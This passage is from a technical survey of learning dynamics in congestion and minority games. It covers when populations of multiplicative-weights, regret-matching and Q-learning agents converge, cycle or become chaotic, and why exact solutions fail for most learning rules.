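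The five-agent calculation suggests that positive-part regret matching would also sort a small group of agents who count their own impact. It doesn't show how long this takes with 101 agents, where the first rounds can produce large regrets that must disappear before agents stop switching. With strategy tables, agents would have to compare tables that each fit only some of the signals, and their regrets could stay positive for much longer.

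## Populations with different starting beliefs, learning speeds and rules

Theorists know most about diverse populations when everyone uses multiplicative weights, which is logit learning without forgetting. Bielawski and colleagues proved in 2025 that when such learners choose between two roads, the population can still settle down, cycle or become chaotic if drivers start with different beliefs and learn at different speeds. These differences affect which outcome occurs.

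### One number for the whole population

Suppose the drivers fall into types. Drivers of type i take the first road with probability xᵢ and learn at speed aᵢ. Let x̄ be the share of all traffic on the first road, and b the share at which the two roads cost the same. After each day, every type updates its probability:

xᵢ → xᵢ / (xᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) exp(aᵢ(x̄ − b))).

The rule is simpler in terms of log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)). They are 0 for a driver who takes each road half the time and about 2.2 for one who takes the first road 90% of the time. Each day, the rule subtracts aᵢ(x̄ − b) from the log-odds of type i. Let s be the running total of x̄ − b since the first day. Then

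log-odds of type i = starting log-odds − aᵢ s.

Every driver reacts to the same number s, and only the starting point and the speed differ. Since s determines every xᵢ, it also determines x̄, and the whole population follows a single equation:

s → s + x̄(s) − b.

The same reduction works for a thousand types or infinitely many. It corresponds to a minority game with one signal, in which the scores can move along only one direction and every other combination of them keeps its starting value. For example, if two drivers have the same learning speed, the ratio of their odds stays constant. If one starts at 90% and the other at 30%, their odds are 9 and 3/7, a ratio of 21. When the first driver has dropped to 50%, the second has dropped to 4.5%.

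The speed a combines the learning rate with the amount of traffic, so doubling the traffic doubles every driver's a. In the simplest logit game, a is four times the intensity of choice Γ, because the log-odds are 2ΓU and U falls by A/N = 2(x̄ − 1/2) in each round, so the log-odds fall by 4Γ(x̄ − 1/2).

### When the traffic settles

A higher s makes every type less likely to take the first road, which lowers x̄. Exactly one value of s therefore gives x̄ = b, and at that value the population stops changing. This is a Nash equilibrium because both roads are then equally good.

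Infinitely many combinations of probabilities balance the roads, but Bielawski and colleagues show that the population can reach only one, which depends on its starting beliefs and learning speeds.

Whether the population gets there depends on the slope of the equation for s, which is

1 − (average of aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ)),

where the average covers the whole population. The slope is always below 1. Since x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, the slope also stays above −1 if every a is below 8. Each round then brings s closer to its resting value, wherever it started. The published theorem requires only that the speeds be small, and an earlier preprint gives the number 8. Because a = 4Γ, this is the threshold Γ = 2 at which identical logit learners start to herd.

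Bielawski and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two types of equal size and b = 0.3. The slow type has speed 1 and starts with a 0.2 probability of taking the first road, while the fast type has speed 3 and starts at 0.6. On the first day x̄ is 0.4, which is 0.1 above b, so s becomes 0.1. The slow type's log-odds fall by 0.1 and the fast type's by 0.3, which moves their probabilities to 0.18 and 0.53. The process ends at s ≈ 0.224, where the slow type takes the first road 17% of the time and the fast type 43%.

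Multiplying both learning speeds by a factor σ leaves the resting probabilities unchanged, but at high σ the population no longer reaches them. In simulations with σ between 0 and 14, the population converges at low values, then cycles and becomes chaotic as σ increases. The slope formula gives σ ≈ 4.6 as the point where convergence ends. The theorem guarantees convergence only up to σ = 8/3, where the fast type's speed reaches 8, so its bound is conservative.

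The table adds two other starting points with the same average use of the first road.

| Starting probabilities (slow, fast) | Resting probabilities (slow, fast) | σ at which the resting point becomes unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6 | 0.17, 0.43 | 4.6 |
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.35, 0.25 | 5.0 |
| 0.6, 0.2 | 0.52, 0.08 | 8.4 |

Swapping the two types' starting beliefs nearly doubles the learning speed that the population can tolerate.

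### Why different beliefs can steady the traffic

The resting point is stable only if the average of a·x(1 − x) there is below 2. The factor x(1 − x) measures how strongly a driver's probability reacts to a change in score. It is 0.25 for a driver who takes each road half the time, 0.09 for one who takes the same road 90% of the time, and almost zero for one who hardly ever changes roads. Drivers with firm habits barely respond to yesterday's traffic, so they contribute little to the overreaction that causes herding.

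If all drivers have the same speed, the condition becomes

a [b(1 − b) − variance of x] < 2.

Any spread in the drivers' probabilities therefore raises the threshold. Suppose the roads balance when 60% of drivers take the first road. If every driver takes it with probability 0.6, the resting point is stable up to a ≈ 8.3 (Γ ≈ 2.1). If half take it with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.3, the resting point is stable up to a ≈ 13.3 (Γ ≈ 3.3). This is why agents who start with different scores can learn faster without herding, as Chakraborti and colleagues noted for the minority game.

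When drivers learn at different speeds, stability also depends on which of them have firm habits. In the first row of the table, the fast learners end up taking the first road with probability near 50%, where they react most. That population becomes unstable at σ ≈ 4.6, slightly lower than when both types take the first road with probability 0.3 (σ ≈ 4.8). In the last row, the fast learners have a firm habit, and the population stays stable up to a much higher σ.

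A small share of fast learners can make an even split of traffic unstable. Suppose 10% of drivers have a = 100 and 90% have a = 1, and all of them start out choosing each of two identical roads about 50% of the time. The average of a·x(1 − x) is about 2.7, so the even split is unstable. The fast drivers alternate between taking the first road 9% and 91% of the time, but the slow drivers hardly change, so that road's share of total traffic alternates only between about 45% and 55%. If 5% of drivers are fast, the average is about 1.5 and the traffic settles.

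The condition covers only small disturbances. For identical drivers that is enough, because Bielawski and colleagues proved in 2023 that a resting point that attracts nearby states attracts all of them. With different beliefs, a large shock can have a lasting effect. If half the drivers choose the first of two identical roads with probability 90% and the other half with probability 10%, all with a = 20, the average of a·x(1 − x) is 1.8, so small disturbances die out. But an accident that cuts one road's share of drivers below about 37% for a day starts a cycle in which that share alternates between roughly 4% and 96%. In this population, the cycle is possible from a ≈ 17.5, while the resting point stays stable against small disturbances up to a ≈ 22.

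### Chaos around a correct average

If b is not 1/2 and every type learns fast enough, the traffic becomes chaotic. The proof uses the equation for s when all learning speeds are very high. If s is negative, almost everyone then takes the first road, which raises s by nearly 1 − b. If s is positive, almost everyone takes the second, which lowers s by nearly b.

Suppose b = 0.7 and s starts so close to zero that the first round makes it only just positive. The second round lowers s to about −0.7, and the third raises it to about −0.4. After three rounds, s is therefore below its starting value, although the first round raised it. A known theorem on such equations implies that a cycle of exactly three rounds exists. Two other classical results then imply cycles of every length and chaos in the sense of Li and Yorke, meaning that there are uncountably many starting points from which any two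 paths keep coming arbitrarily close to each other and then separating again. If b is 1/2, the argument fails because s is about zero after three rounds instead of clearly negative.

Even under Li–Yorke chaos, most starting points may lead to a regular cycle, but the simulations provide evidence that erratic behaviour is common. In one simulation, Bielawski and colleagues gave 999 types learning speeds between 6 and 42 (Γ between 1.5 and 10.5) and widely different starting beliefs. After 20,000 rounds, each type's probability was still changing irregularly from one round to the next.

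The average use of the first road nevertheless converges to b at any learning speed. The sum s of all past differences between x̄ and b stays bounded because it falls whenever it is above its resting value and rises whenever it is below. A single day can raise s by less than 1 − b or lower it by less than b, so after an initial phase s stays within an interval of length 1. Over any later stretch of T days, the average use of the first road therefore differs from b by at most 1/T, or one percentage point over 100 days.

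The average costs of the two roads are therefore equal too. A driver who compared long-run averages would have no reason to prefer either road, even while the traffic swung wildly. The swings still raise the average cost per driver. If the roads cost (1 − b)x̄ and b(1 − x̄), this average is b(1 − b) at equilibrium, and swings add the variance of x̄. If b = 0.3 and the share on the first road alternates between 10% and 50%, the average cost is 19% higher than at equilibrium. The worst possible swings, between 0% and 100%, double it. In the simulations, chaotic traffic sometimes had a lower average cost than the regular cycles that appeared at lower learning speeds.

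A single type's long-run average doesn't have to match its equilibrium probability. In the example with speeds 1 and 3, both types' long-run averages shift as σ rises above the threshold, although the average over the two types remains 0.3.

Bielawski and colleagues present the result as a mathematical version of what Arthur saw in his El Farol simulations. Arthur's mean came out right because his pool of predictors was unbiased, but here the mean comes out right because drivers never forget a payoff. Any lasting excess on one road therefore keeps adding to s until drivers leave that road.

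### Speeds that change over time

Programmers usually make learning rates shrink, which restores the no-regret guarantee, but in a large population this can take a long time to help. If a starts at 800 and falls as one over the square root of the number of rounds, it takes 10,000 rounds to reach 8. Doubling the traffic doubles a, so reaching 8 takes four times as long. If the traffic also grows as the square root of time, a never falls, and *The route to chaos in routing games* shows that the chaos can then continue forever.

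*Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023) studies agents that raise or lower their learning rates according to a measure similar to regret, rather than on a fixed schedule. It finds that chaos still occurs in large congestion games, so letting agents adjust their own learning rates doesn't reliably prevent it.

*On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compares multiplicative weights with a model of biological selection and a model in which agents imitate others who earn more. All three follow the replicator equation when steps are very small, but with larger steps they can behave very differently, even in symmetric games with two players and two options. A population that mixes these rules therefore needs its own analysis, even if the replicator equation describes each rule separately.

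### Why regret matchers become alike

Under multiplicative weights, differences in agents' starting beliefs persist forever. Hu and colleagues (2025) prove that these differences disappear over time under smooth regret matching, which applies softmax to average regrets.

Each agent's average regret R moves towards its newest regret by a fraction 1/t in round t. Hu and colleagues describe a population by the density p(R, t) of agents at each value of R, which changes as

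∂p/∂t = −∇ · [p (r̄ − R)/t],

where r̄ is the population's average newest regret. This is a continuity equation, like the one for the density of Q-learners' estimates, but here everyone moves towards the same point r̄. An agent that is far away moves faster, so the cloud of agents contracts. The gap between any two agents shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and the variance of the regrets in proportion to 1/t². After ten rounds, the gaps are a tenth of their initial size.

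The density equation is too hard to solve in general, so Hu and colleagues track the mean and the variance instead. The mean depends on the variance because softmax is a curved function. If half the agents have log-odds of 0 and half have log-odds of 4, they choose the first option 74% of the time on average. An agent with the average log-odds of 2 would choose it 88% of the time. To obtain an equation for the mean, Hu and colleagues expand this curve around the mean and drop all terms beyond the variance, a technique called moment closure:

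dR̄/dt ≈ (1/t) [f(R̄) − R̄ + ½ f″(R̄) × variance],

where f(R̄) is the newest regret when everyone has the average regret R̄. As the variance disappears, the last term does too. The population then behaves like a single smooth Q-learner, which is why it converges in weighted potential games.

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on six small games with 100 agents in each population. In the Battle of the Sexes, where two sides want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the agents within each population had become identical by round 14. The game has three logit equilibria, and the initial regrets influenced which one the agents reached. Initial differences between agents can therefore affect the outcome even if they later disappear.

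Their proof doesn't establish that agents become alike under the original regret matching rule, although they claim this happens under any choice rule. An agent's newest regret depends on its own earnings, which differ between agents, but the proof replaces this regret with the population average. The replacement is harmless for softmax, where an agent's own earnings cancel out, but not for the original regret matching rule. Hu and colleagues also note that differences generally persist among Q-learners.

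### Summing, averaging and forgetting

The two theorems don't conflict, because agents using multiplicative weights store the sum of their payoffs, while agents using smooth regret matching store the average. Suppose two agents see the same payoffs, but one starts with a higher score for the first road. The table shows what happens to that lead under each rule.

| Rule | Share of the initial lead left after t rounds | Weight of the newest payoff | Long-run behaviour on two roads |
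|---|---|---|---|
| Summed payoffs | All of it | Constant | One of many equilibria if learning is slow, cycles or chaos if it is fast |
| Forgetting at rate λ | (1 − λ)ᵗ | Constant | One logit equilibrium if learning is slow, cycles or chaos if it is fast |
| Average payoff | About 1/t | Falls as 1/t | Logit equilibrium |

With λ = 0.01, half of the initial lead is gone after 69 rounds. Forgetting removes only the differences in starting beliefs, so agents who learn at different speeds still end up with different habits. For example, if the two types with speeds 1 and 3 forget 10% of their scores in each round and b = 0.3, the slow type ends up taking the first road 41% of the time and the fast type 26%, whatever they believed at first. The average is about 34%, because forgetting pulls the population towards an even split.

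As λ approaches zero, the two probabilities approach 39% and 21%, which average 30%. A population that never forgets reaches the same equilibrium if every driver starts undecided. So even a tiny amount of forgetting selects one equilibrium from the infinitely many possible without it.

Forgetting can remove the stability that different beliefs provide. Suppose drivers choose between two identical roads, with half taking the first road with probability 90% and half with probability 10%, and all have a = 16, or Γ = 4. The average of a·x(1 − x) is 1.44 and the even split is stable, although identical drivers would herd at this learning speed. If the drivers forget 0.1% of their scores in each round, their habits weaken, and after about 220 rounds their probabilities are 85% and 15%. The even split then becomes unstable and the population starts to herd.

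### Agents with different memories

Agents can also differ in how quickly they forget, and Mosetti and colleagues study minority games in which groups of agents learn on different time scales. In the game without signals, the stability condition for such a mixture is simple. A group that plays alone starts to herd when Γ reaches 2 − λ. If several groups play together near an even split, the even split is stable when

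the average of Γᵢ/(2 − λᵢ) over all agents is below 1.

Each term measures how close a group is to its own threshold. Suppose half the agents react only to the last round (λ = 1) and have Γ = 1.5. They would herd on their own, because their threshold is 1. The other half never forget and have Γ = 0.8, below their threshold of 2. The average is (1.5 + 0.4)/2 = 0.95, so the mixed population is stable. Agents who would be stable on their own can therefore keep the others from herding. If the second group had Γ = 1.2 instead, the average would be 1.05 and both groups would herd, even though the second would still be stable on its own.

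### Mixed populations with strategy tables

With strategy tables, the exact solution allows each agent its own learning speed Γ. Above the critical α, these differences don't affect the resting state, but differences in how agents judge their payoffs do. *On the transition to efficiency in Minority Games* (Galla and De Martino, 2007) examines whether a population can still eliminate all predictable imbalances (H = 0) when only some agents use the learning rule that achieves this.

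The label "optimal" for agents who follow this rule is potentially misleading, because they are the naive learners of the standard game, who are optimal only in making the outcome unpredictable.

In the first version of the game, a share q of the agents is naive. Each of the others misjudges its own impact by a random amount, counting its own choice more than once. H = 0 is still possible for any q above zero, but the critical α falls as q does and reaches zero when there are no naive agents. At the critical point, the number of agents who keep switching between tables equals the number of signals, as in the standard game, but here only naive agents count. The other agents end up using both tables equally often, so they don't help to balance the signals.

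The equations of Galla and De Martino give these critical values:

| Share of naive agents, q | Critical α | Agents needed to eliminate the predictable imbalances of 1,000 signals |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.337 | about 3,000 |
| 75% | 0.21 | about 4,700 |
| 50% | 0.11 | about 9,200 |
| 10% | 0.006 | about 170,000 |

A small group of naive learners is therefore enough in principle, but only if the population is enormous relative to the number of signals.

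The result doesn't extend to mixtures in which some agents partly correct for their own impact in the right direction. If a fixed share of the population does so, a different transition seems to come first. Beyond that transition, the long-run state depends on the starting scores, and H stays positive.

Their second version resembles an El Farol problem in which people disagree about how full the bar may get. Each agent scores its tables against its own comfort level. If every agent's level is different, average attendance never exactly matches the average comfort level, at any α. It can match if a positive share of the agents have exactly the same level. When the levels are spread symmetrically, that shared level has to be at the centre of the distribution. Galla and De Martino simulated a population in which a share q had a level of 0.5 and the rest had levels spread evenly between 0 and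 1, and the results agreed with the theory.

In the third version, agents can stay out of the market, and their incentives to do so differ. Producers always trade, while speculators trade only when their table has been doing well enough. If there is one producer per signal and no speculator has an incentive either way, the imbalances become unpredictable above about 4.15 speculators per signal. If speculators have different incentives, the imbalances can still become unpredictable as long as some speculators have no incentive either way.

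In all three versions, the population can reach the unpredictable state only if a sizeable group of agents responds to exactly the same imbalance. Their scores then move together in only as many directions as there are signals, just as the log-odds of all drivers on two roads follow the single number s. An agent with its own comfort level or its own estimate of its impact responds to a slightly different imbalance, so its scores leave those shared directions.

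## Why exact solutions fail for most other learners

Results that the literature calls exact differ widely in strength. For the standard minority game above the critical α, a formula for the final state gives the volatility without simulation. An effective-agent equation is also exact for an infinite population, but it still has to be solved, and nobody has fully solved it below the critical α. A convergence theorem proves that play settles and identifies the kind of state it settles in, but usually doesn't give the volatility there.

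Hu and colleagues proved that regret matchers converge to logit equilibria in weighted potential games, even though they call their density equation for these agents analytically unsolvable. The formula for the final state does not cover most learners outside the standard minority game, because it relies on five properties of that game that other rules and settings lack.

| Property of the solved game | Where it is missing |
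|---|---|
| Every score moves with the same public number, A | Own-payoff feedback, regret matching |
| Scores add up forever | Forgetting, Q-learning |
| Some function always falls as the agents learn | Games in which agents affect each other in opposite ways |
| Choice probabilities change smoothly with the scores | Epsilon-greedy choice, regret matching |
| Signals come up at random, whatever the agents do | Q-learners whose states are past outcomes |

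Chakraborti and colleagues report a result by De Sanctis and Galla that covers part of this list. If each agent's score difference changes by a function of A times the difference between the agent's tables, learning solves a set of linear equations like the set behind the critical α. No such equations hold, and no transition appears, if agents respond to different values of A, if they discount old scores, or if the payoff contains an extra constant.

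### Private noise

In the standard game, two agents with the same tables and starting scores always have the same scores, because both update every table with the same A. Under own-payoff feedback, their scores drift apart. Suppose both of an agent's tables prescribe +1 and A is 11. With full feedback, both tables lose 11 points and the gap between their scores stays the same. With own-payoff feedback, only the table the agent used loses points, so the gap changes by 11 in a direction that depends on the agent's random choice.

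These private changes don't average out in a large population. Scores are divided by P, so each change is about √N/P, and the sum of P such changes with random signs is about √(N/P). The noise that all agents share is the same size.

Own-payoff feedback can also reverse the direction of learning. Suppose an agent's tables pay −1 and −2 on average, and the agent uses the better one 90% of the time. If it only adds up the payoffs it receives, the better table's score falls at a rate of 0.9 and the worse table's at a rate of 0.2, so the agent drifts towards the worse table. This raises the predictability H, which full-feedback learning lowers. Dividing each payoff by the probability of using the table corrects the drift, but makes every update of the rarely used table ten times as large. Q-learning corrects it by storing averages, so scores no longer accumulate.

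The linear minority game without signals is an exception. An agent that plays +1 subtracts A from the score of +1, and an agent that plays −1 adds A to the score of −1. In both cases the score of +1 minus the score of −1 falls by A, so agents who add up their own payoffs still respond to one public number.

Even with full feedback, regret matching depends on each agent's private earnings, which help determine which regrets are positive. Two agents that observed the same payoffs but made different choices can therefore behave differently in the next round.

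### One forgetting rate or several

For drivers on two roads who never forget, a single running total s describes the whole population. This reduction survives if everyone forgets at the same rate λ. After t rounds,

log-odds of type i = (1 − λ)ᵗ × starting log-odds − aᵢ s,

where the running total now follows s → (1 − λ)s + x̄ − b. The starting beliefs fade at a known rate. After that, one equation for s describes everybody, including drivers who learn at different speeds.

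The reduction fails if forgetting rates differ. Suppose one driver never forgets and another forgets half of the old score each day. If the first road has an excess of 0.1 on Monday and a shortfall of 0.1 on Tuesday, the second driver's total is 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05. If the shortfall comes first, it is +0.05. The first driver's total is 0 in both cases, so it doesn't determine the second driver's, and describing the population takes one number for each forgetting rate.

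We can still easily calculate when an even split is stable in such a mixture. But the proof of chaos on two roads doesn't carry over, because the theorem that a three-round cycle implies chaos applies only to equations in one variable.

### Why forgetting removes frozen agents

With strategy tables, even a common forgetting rate is enough to lose the formula. Generating functionals still give an exact equation for the effective agent. Compared with the equation of Heimel and Coolen, only the factor 1 − λ is new:

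q(t+1) = (1 − λ)q(t) − α Σ R(t,t′) sgn q(t′) + √α · noise(t).

The difficulty is in solving it. Let z be the constant part of an agent's noise and m its average choice. Without forgetting, averaging the equation over a long time gives

growth rate of the score difference = √α z − αm/(1 + χ).

If the growth rate is zero, the agent is fickle and the equation determines m. If it isn't zero, the agent is frozen and m is +1 or −1, so there is one unknown in either case.

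With forgetting, no score can grow forever. A steady push of 0.05 per update takes the score difference to 50 after 1,000 updates if the agent never forgets, but with λ = 0.01 the difference levels off at 5. The growth rate on the left is then zero for every agent, and λ times the average score difference replaces it. The equation now has two unknowns, m and the average score difference. A score difference that averages 5 might fall below zero often or almost never, depending on how the agent's noise varies over time.

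Challet, De Martino and colleagues ran into this problem in *Minority games with finite score memory*, which studies a game where each speculator holds one table and can stay out, while producers always trade. In their simulations, the shares of speculators who always played or never played seemed to fall to zero for any positive λ, though very slowly. They also could not find a function that learning minimises, which rules out the replica method.

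With no exact solution available, one study used a numerical technique called the Eissfeller–Opper method. It simulates many copies of the effective agent (250,000 in this study) and averages over them to calculate the correlations and responses in each round. This avoids the errors of a finite population, but it follows the learning step by step and yields no formula. The study found that forgetting generally increased the fluctuations, especially when there were many speculators per signal.

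Short simulations are not a safe substitute for exact solutions, because large fluctuations can take a long time to appear. In *Stylized facts in minority games with memory*, Challet, Marsili and De Martino simulated 1,600 speculators with P = 32 signals and λ = 0.1. Scores were multiplied by 1 − λ/P in each round, so the agents' memory was about 320 rounds long. Fluctuations stayed mild for much longer than that before swings proportional to the number of speculators began. Each swing was tied to one particular signal, which could change over time.

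### Kinds of forgetting that theory can handle

Forgetting alone doesn't make a game unsolvable. In the failed cases, agents both forget and always use the table with the higher score, so their choices jump when the scores cross. Heimel and Coolen's agents also make such jumps, but their scores accumulate, so the growth rate separates frozen from fickle agents. If agents instead forget, learn slowly and choose by the logit rule, their scores hardly fluctuate. An agent's average choice then follows directly from its score, so the second unknown disappears.

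Marsili, Mulet and colleagues, in *Learning to coordinate in a complex and non-stationary world*, used this for agents who account for their own impact. With slow learning, the population minimises

σ² − (2λ/Γ) × (sum of the entropies of the agents' choices),

apart from a constant. Smooth Q-learning has a function of the same form, a potential plus an exploration bonus. For naive agents, the same calculation gives H in place of σ².

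At α = 0.1, the replica method predicts a transition at λ/Γ ≈ 0.46. With Γ = 1, agents at the transition forget about 37% of their scores per P rounds. Agents with a longer memory coordinate well, while those with a shorter memory can't learn how their tables fit together with everyone else's and play at random. Simulations agree with the predicted volatility apart from small discrepancies.

Finding the minimum isn't always enough to predict where learning ends up. When simulated agents learned fast and started with equal scores, some populations below the transition reached the coordinated state, and others stayed in a state with large fluctuations. None of the populations with the fastest learners and fairly short memories reached the coordinated state.

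In the same paper, volatility in a changing environment was lowest when agents had a finite memory, because agents who never forget keep using outdated scores. About 316 agents faced 32 signals, and every 1,000 rounds the modellers redrew all tables' prescriptions for one of the signals. Agents who always used their best table and forgot about 8% of their scores per round kept σ²/N near 0.01, with occasional excursions. Those who forgot about 11% coordinated at first, then jumped to a σ²/N of about 1 and always returned there.

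Physicists have also removed the difficulty by changing the game. In the spherical minority game, an agent's use of its tables equals its score difference, instead of the sign or the tanh of that difference, and one constraint on the whole population keeps the scores from diverging. This makes the effective-agent equation linear, so Gaussian noise stays Gaussian and the correlations and responses can be calculated without simulating agents. Chakraborti and colleagues report that this game has an exact solution on both sides of its transitions, with or without forgetting. The drawback is that agents may use their tables in impossible proportions, such as a weight of 3 on one and −2 on the other.

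An epsilon-greedy Q-learner stores averages of past payoffs and switches abruptly between options. With ε = 0.1, a change of 0.002 in one estimate can move its probability of going to the bar from 5% to 95%. Softmax Q-learners avoid this abrupt switch but still have private noise when each agent sees only its own payoff.

### States that the agents create

In the exact solution, each signal comes up equally often, but if the signal is the record of recent winners, the agents' play determines how often each record appears. Chakraborti and colleagues say that random and real records give different volatilities. They attribute researchers' early belief that the source of the signal hardly mattered when H is zero to simulations that were too small. Coolen eventually derived an exact dynamical solution for real records, which Chakraborti and colleagues call a mathematical tour de force. So a signal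 that depends on play doesn't rule out a solution for logit learners.

For Q-learners, the record determines both which estimates an agent uses and which it updates. In the model of Zheng and colleagues, each agent's state is last week's attendance. Once the agents share the bar evenly, that state is always 50 or 51, so at most four of each agent's 204 estimates can still change. The other 200 keep the values they had when their states last occurred. In the standard game, by contrast, all P signals keep recurring. Discounting also links the states, because each estimate includes the value of the next state, which depends on everyone's choices.

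In 2013, Chakraborti and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported analytical results for Q-learning or similar rules in the minority game, although some such results seemed within reach. Later studies of Q-learners in this game, by Zhang and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues, rely on simulations and numerical solutions.

### The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game

The functions that learning minimises in the earlier examples all exist because agents affect each other symmetrically. If agent 1 crowds agent 2, agent 2 crowds agent 1 equally. Suppose instead that agent 1 wants to match agent 2, and agent 2 wants to avoid agent 1. If both play +1, agent 2 gains by moving to −1. Agent 1 then gains by following, agent 2 by returning to +1, and agent 1 by following again. Each of these four moves helps the agent who makes it, but together they return the pair to where it started, so no function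 of the agents' actions can fall with every such move.

Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud (2023), in *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions*, studied a large population in which such relations are random. They call this the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick (SK) game, after a standard model of spin glasses. Each agent chooses +1 or −1, and every other agent's choice raises or lowers its reward by a fixed random amount. The paper calls the learning rule Q-learning, but the agents update their estimates after every round, whichever option they chose, so in the terms used here they are logit learners who forget.

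Chan and Galla (2026), in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game*, built the game from ordinary two-player payoffs and derived its effective-agent equation. Let J_ij be the amount by which agent i prefers +1 to −1 when agent j plays +1. If j plays −1, the preference is reversed. In the linear minority game, J_ij is −2 for every pair. In the SK game it is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1/(N − 1), and its correlation with J_ji is ρ. At ρ = 1 all effects are mutual, and at ρ = −1 every pair consists of a pursuer and an evader. In the limit of slow learning, agent i's average choice follows

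dmᵢ/dt = (1 − mᵢ²) [Σⱼ J_ij mⱼ − T ln((1 + mᵢ)/(1 − mᵢ))],

where T = λ/Γ is the exploration rate. This is smooth Q-learning with two options.

For an infinite population, the sum over the other agents turns into Gaussian noise plus a memory term,

ρ ∫ G(t,t′) m(t′) dt′,

where G is the average response to an earlier push. An agent's choice affects the others, and their reactions affect the agent later. If ρ = 0, these reactions are as likely to help as to harm, so they cancel and the memory term vanishes.

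Here forgetting makes the equation easier to solve. If play settles, each agent has a constant m and constant noise, so setting the bracket to zero gives m for each value of the noise. Chan and Galla then check whether this resting state is stable.

If no agent has a built-in preference, every agent ends up choosing each of its two options with probability 1/2 when T is large. Close to that state, the equation becomes dmᵢ/dt ≈ Σⱼ J_ij mⱼ − 2T mᵢ. For a large random matrix J of this type, the largest real part of the eigenvalues is 1 + ρ, so the state is stable only if T is above (1 + ρ)/2.

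| Correlation ρ between J_ij and J_ji | Critical T | What usually happens at low T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all effects mutual) | 1 | Play settles in one of many resting states |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | Play settles in one of many resting states |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | Play never settles |
| −1 (pursuers and evaders) | 0 | Coin-tossing is stable at any T above zero |

In simulations of 100 agents with ρ = −0.5, all agents settled into coin-tossing at T = 0.3, while at T = 0.1 their choice probabilities kept changing. These categories describe very large populations, and a few small games behave differently from the rest.

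Built-in preferences make learning more stable. In a second version, each agent has a random bias towards one option. At ρ = −0.5 and T = 0.2, coin-tossing is unstable without the bias, but play settled when the bias was of moderate size. Biased agents have values of m near +1 or −1, so the factor 1 − m² is small and they react weakly to everyone else.

In a third version, speculators can stay out, while producers always play. A higher cost of playing makes learning more stable because speculators take part less often. Adding speculators destabilises the game at first, but when the cost is positive and not too large, adding still more can make it stable again. Chan and Galla suggest that speculators then play less because there are fewer producers to exploit.

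Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that, if effects between agents are mutual, agents reach average rewards well above those of random play but clearly below the best possible. A long memory helps, overreaction to recent rounds leads to cycles or chaos, and some randomness in learning improves the result. Small changes in the interactions can lead to a completely different resting state, so nobody can predict which agents will do well. The later review *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) concludes, as Herbert Simon did, that agents in complex situations must accept satisfactory solutions instead of optimal ones.

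This conclusion applies only partly to shared resources. The bar problem and the simple minority game have no random interactions, and any even split is as good as possible. The closest match is the minority game with strategy tables, played by agents who account for their own impact. Its interactions are random and mutual, and it has exponentially many equilibria. The starting scores determine which one the agents reach.

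### Random games and random networks

The SK game has many agents and two options. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2024) studies the opposite case, with few agents and a very large number of options. Payoffs are random, and agents use smooth Q-learning, updating every option. An exact equation again describes the learning, but for one typical option instead of one typical agent. It gives the exploration rate above which learning leads to a unique resting point. This rate rises with the number of agents and with how closely their payoffs agree. For many agents with identical payoffs, it is about twice the rate for zero-sum games.

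Although softmax never gives an option zero probability, the theory predicts that in games where payoffs are not opposed, a fixed share of the options becomes almost extinct, meaning that their probabilities shrink faster than one over the number of options as the game grows. For two players with unrelated payoffs and T = 1.8, that share is 0.74%. In simulations, a group of almost unused options appeared as the games grew, but it matched the theory only approximately.

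Convergence theorems cover more kinds of games than exact solutions do, because they don't need random payoffs or infinite populations. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* proves that smooth Q-learning converges to a single logit equilibrium if every agent explores enough. The required exploration rate T depends on how many others each agent interacts with and how strongly. In the linear minority game with 101 agents, each agent interacts with 100 others, and one opponent's switch changes a payoff by 2, so the theorem requires T above 200. If each agent competed with only two neighbours on a ring, T = 4 would be enough for any number of agents.

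The condition is sufficient but much stricter than necessary. In the linear minority game, coin-tossing is already stable under smooth Q-learning when T is above 1. Requiring a T of 200 keeps the agents so close to random choice that they learn almost nothing.

In *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025), Leonte, Hussain and colleagues extended the result to random networks, in which each pair of agents is connected with probability p and all connected pairs play the same game. With high probability, learning converges if T exceeds a bound whose main term is the expected number of neighbours, (N − 1)p. With 200 agents, that is about 10 neighbours for p = 0.05 and about 149 for p = 0.75. In simulations of a variant of rock-paper-scissors, exploration rates below 2 were enough for learning to converge with more than 150 agents at p = 0.05, but at p = 0.75 it could fail to converge with as few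 as 25.

A bar, where every guest affects every other, corresponds to p = 1. The network results are more relevant to resources that agents share with a few neighbours, such as local parking places or radio channels.

### Limits that apply to any rule

Some obstacles come from the games themselves. *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004) proves that finding a pure equilibrium of a general congestion game is as hard as any problem in PLS, a class of problems where the goal is to find a state that no single small change can improve. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for the hardest of these problems. Any sequence of selfish improvements ends in an equilibrium, because each one raises the potential, but the sequence can be exponentially long. The paper also gives a fast method for the case where all drivers have the same starting point and destination.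 In the minority game without signals, an equilibrium is obvious, so the agents' problem is to agree on one.

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) proved in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* that the replicator equation, which slow logit learners follow, can imitate practically any dynamical system in a suitably chosen game. Their example reproduces the Lorenz attractor, a famous case of chaos from a simplified weather model. Any general formula for the long-run behaviour of logit learners must therefore use the special structure of the game.

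Leonte and colleagues cite two further theorems. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no uncoupled rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if an agent's learning doesn't depend on the other agents' payoffs, as in logit learning, Q-learning and regret matching. Milionis and colleagues showed in 2023 that a wide class of learning rules can't guarantee even approximate equilibria. Despite these theorems, agents in congestion games can still reach equilibrium if they learn slowly enough from all their options, because their learning then keeps raising the potential.
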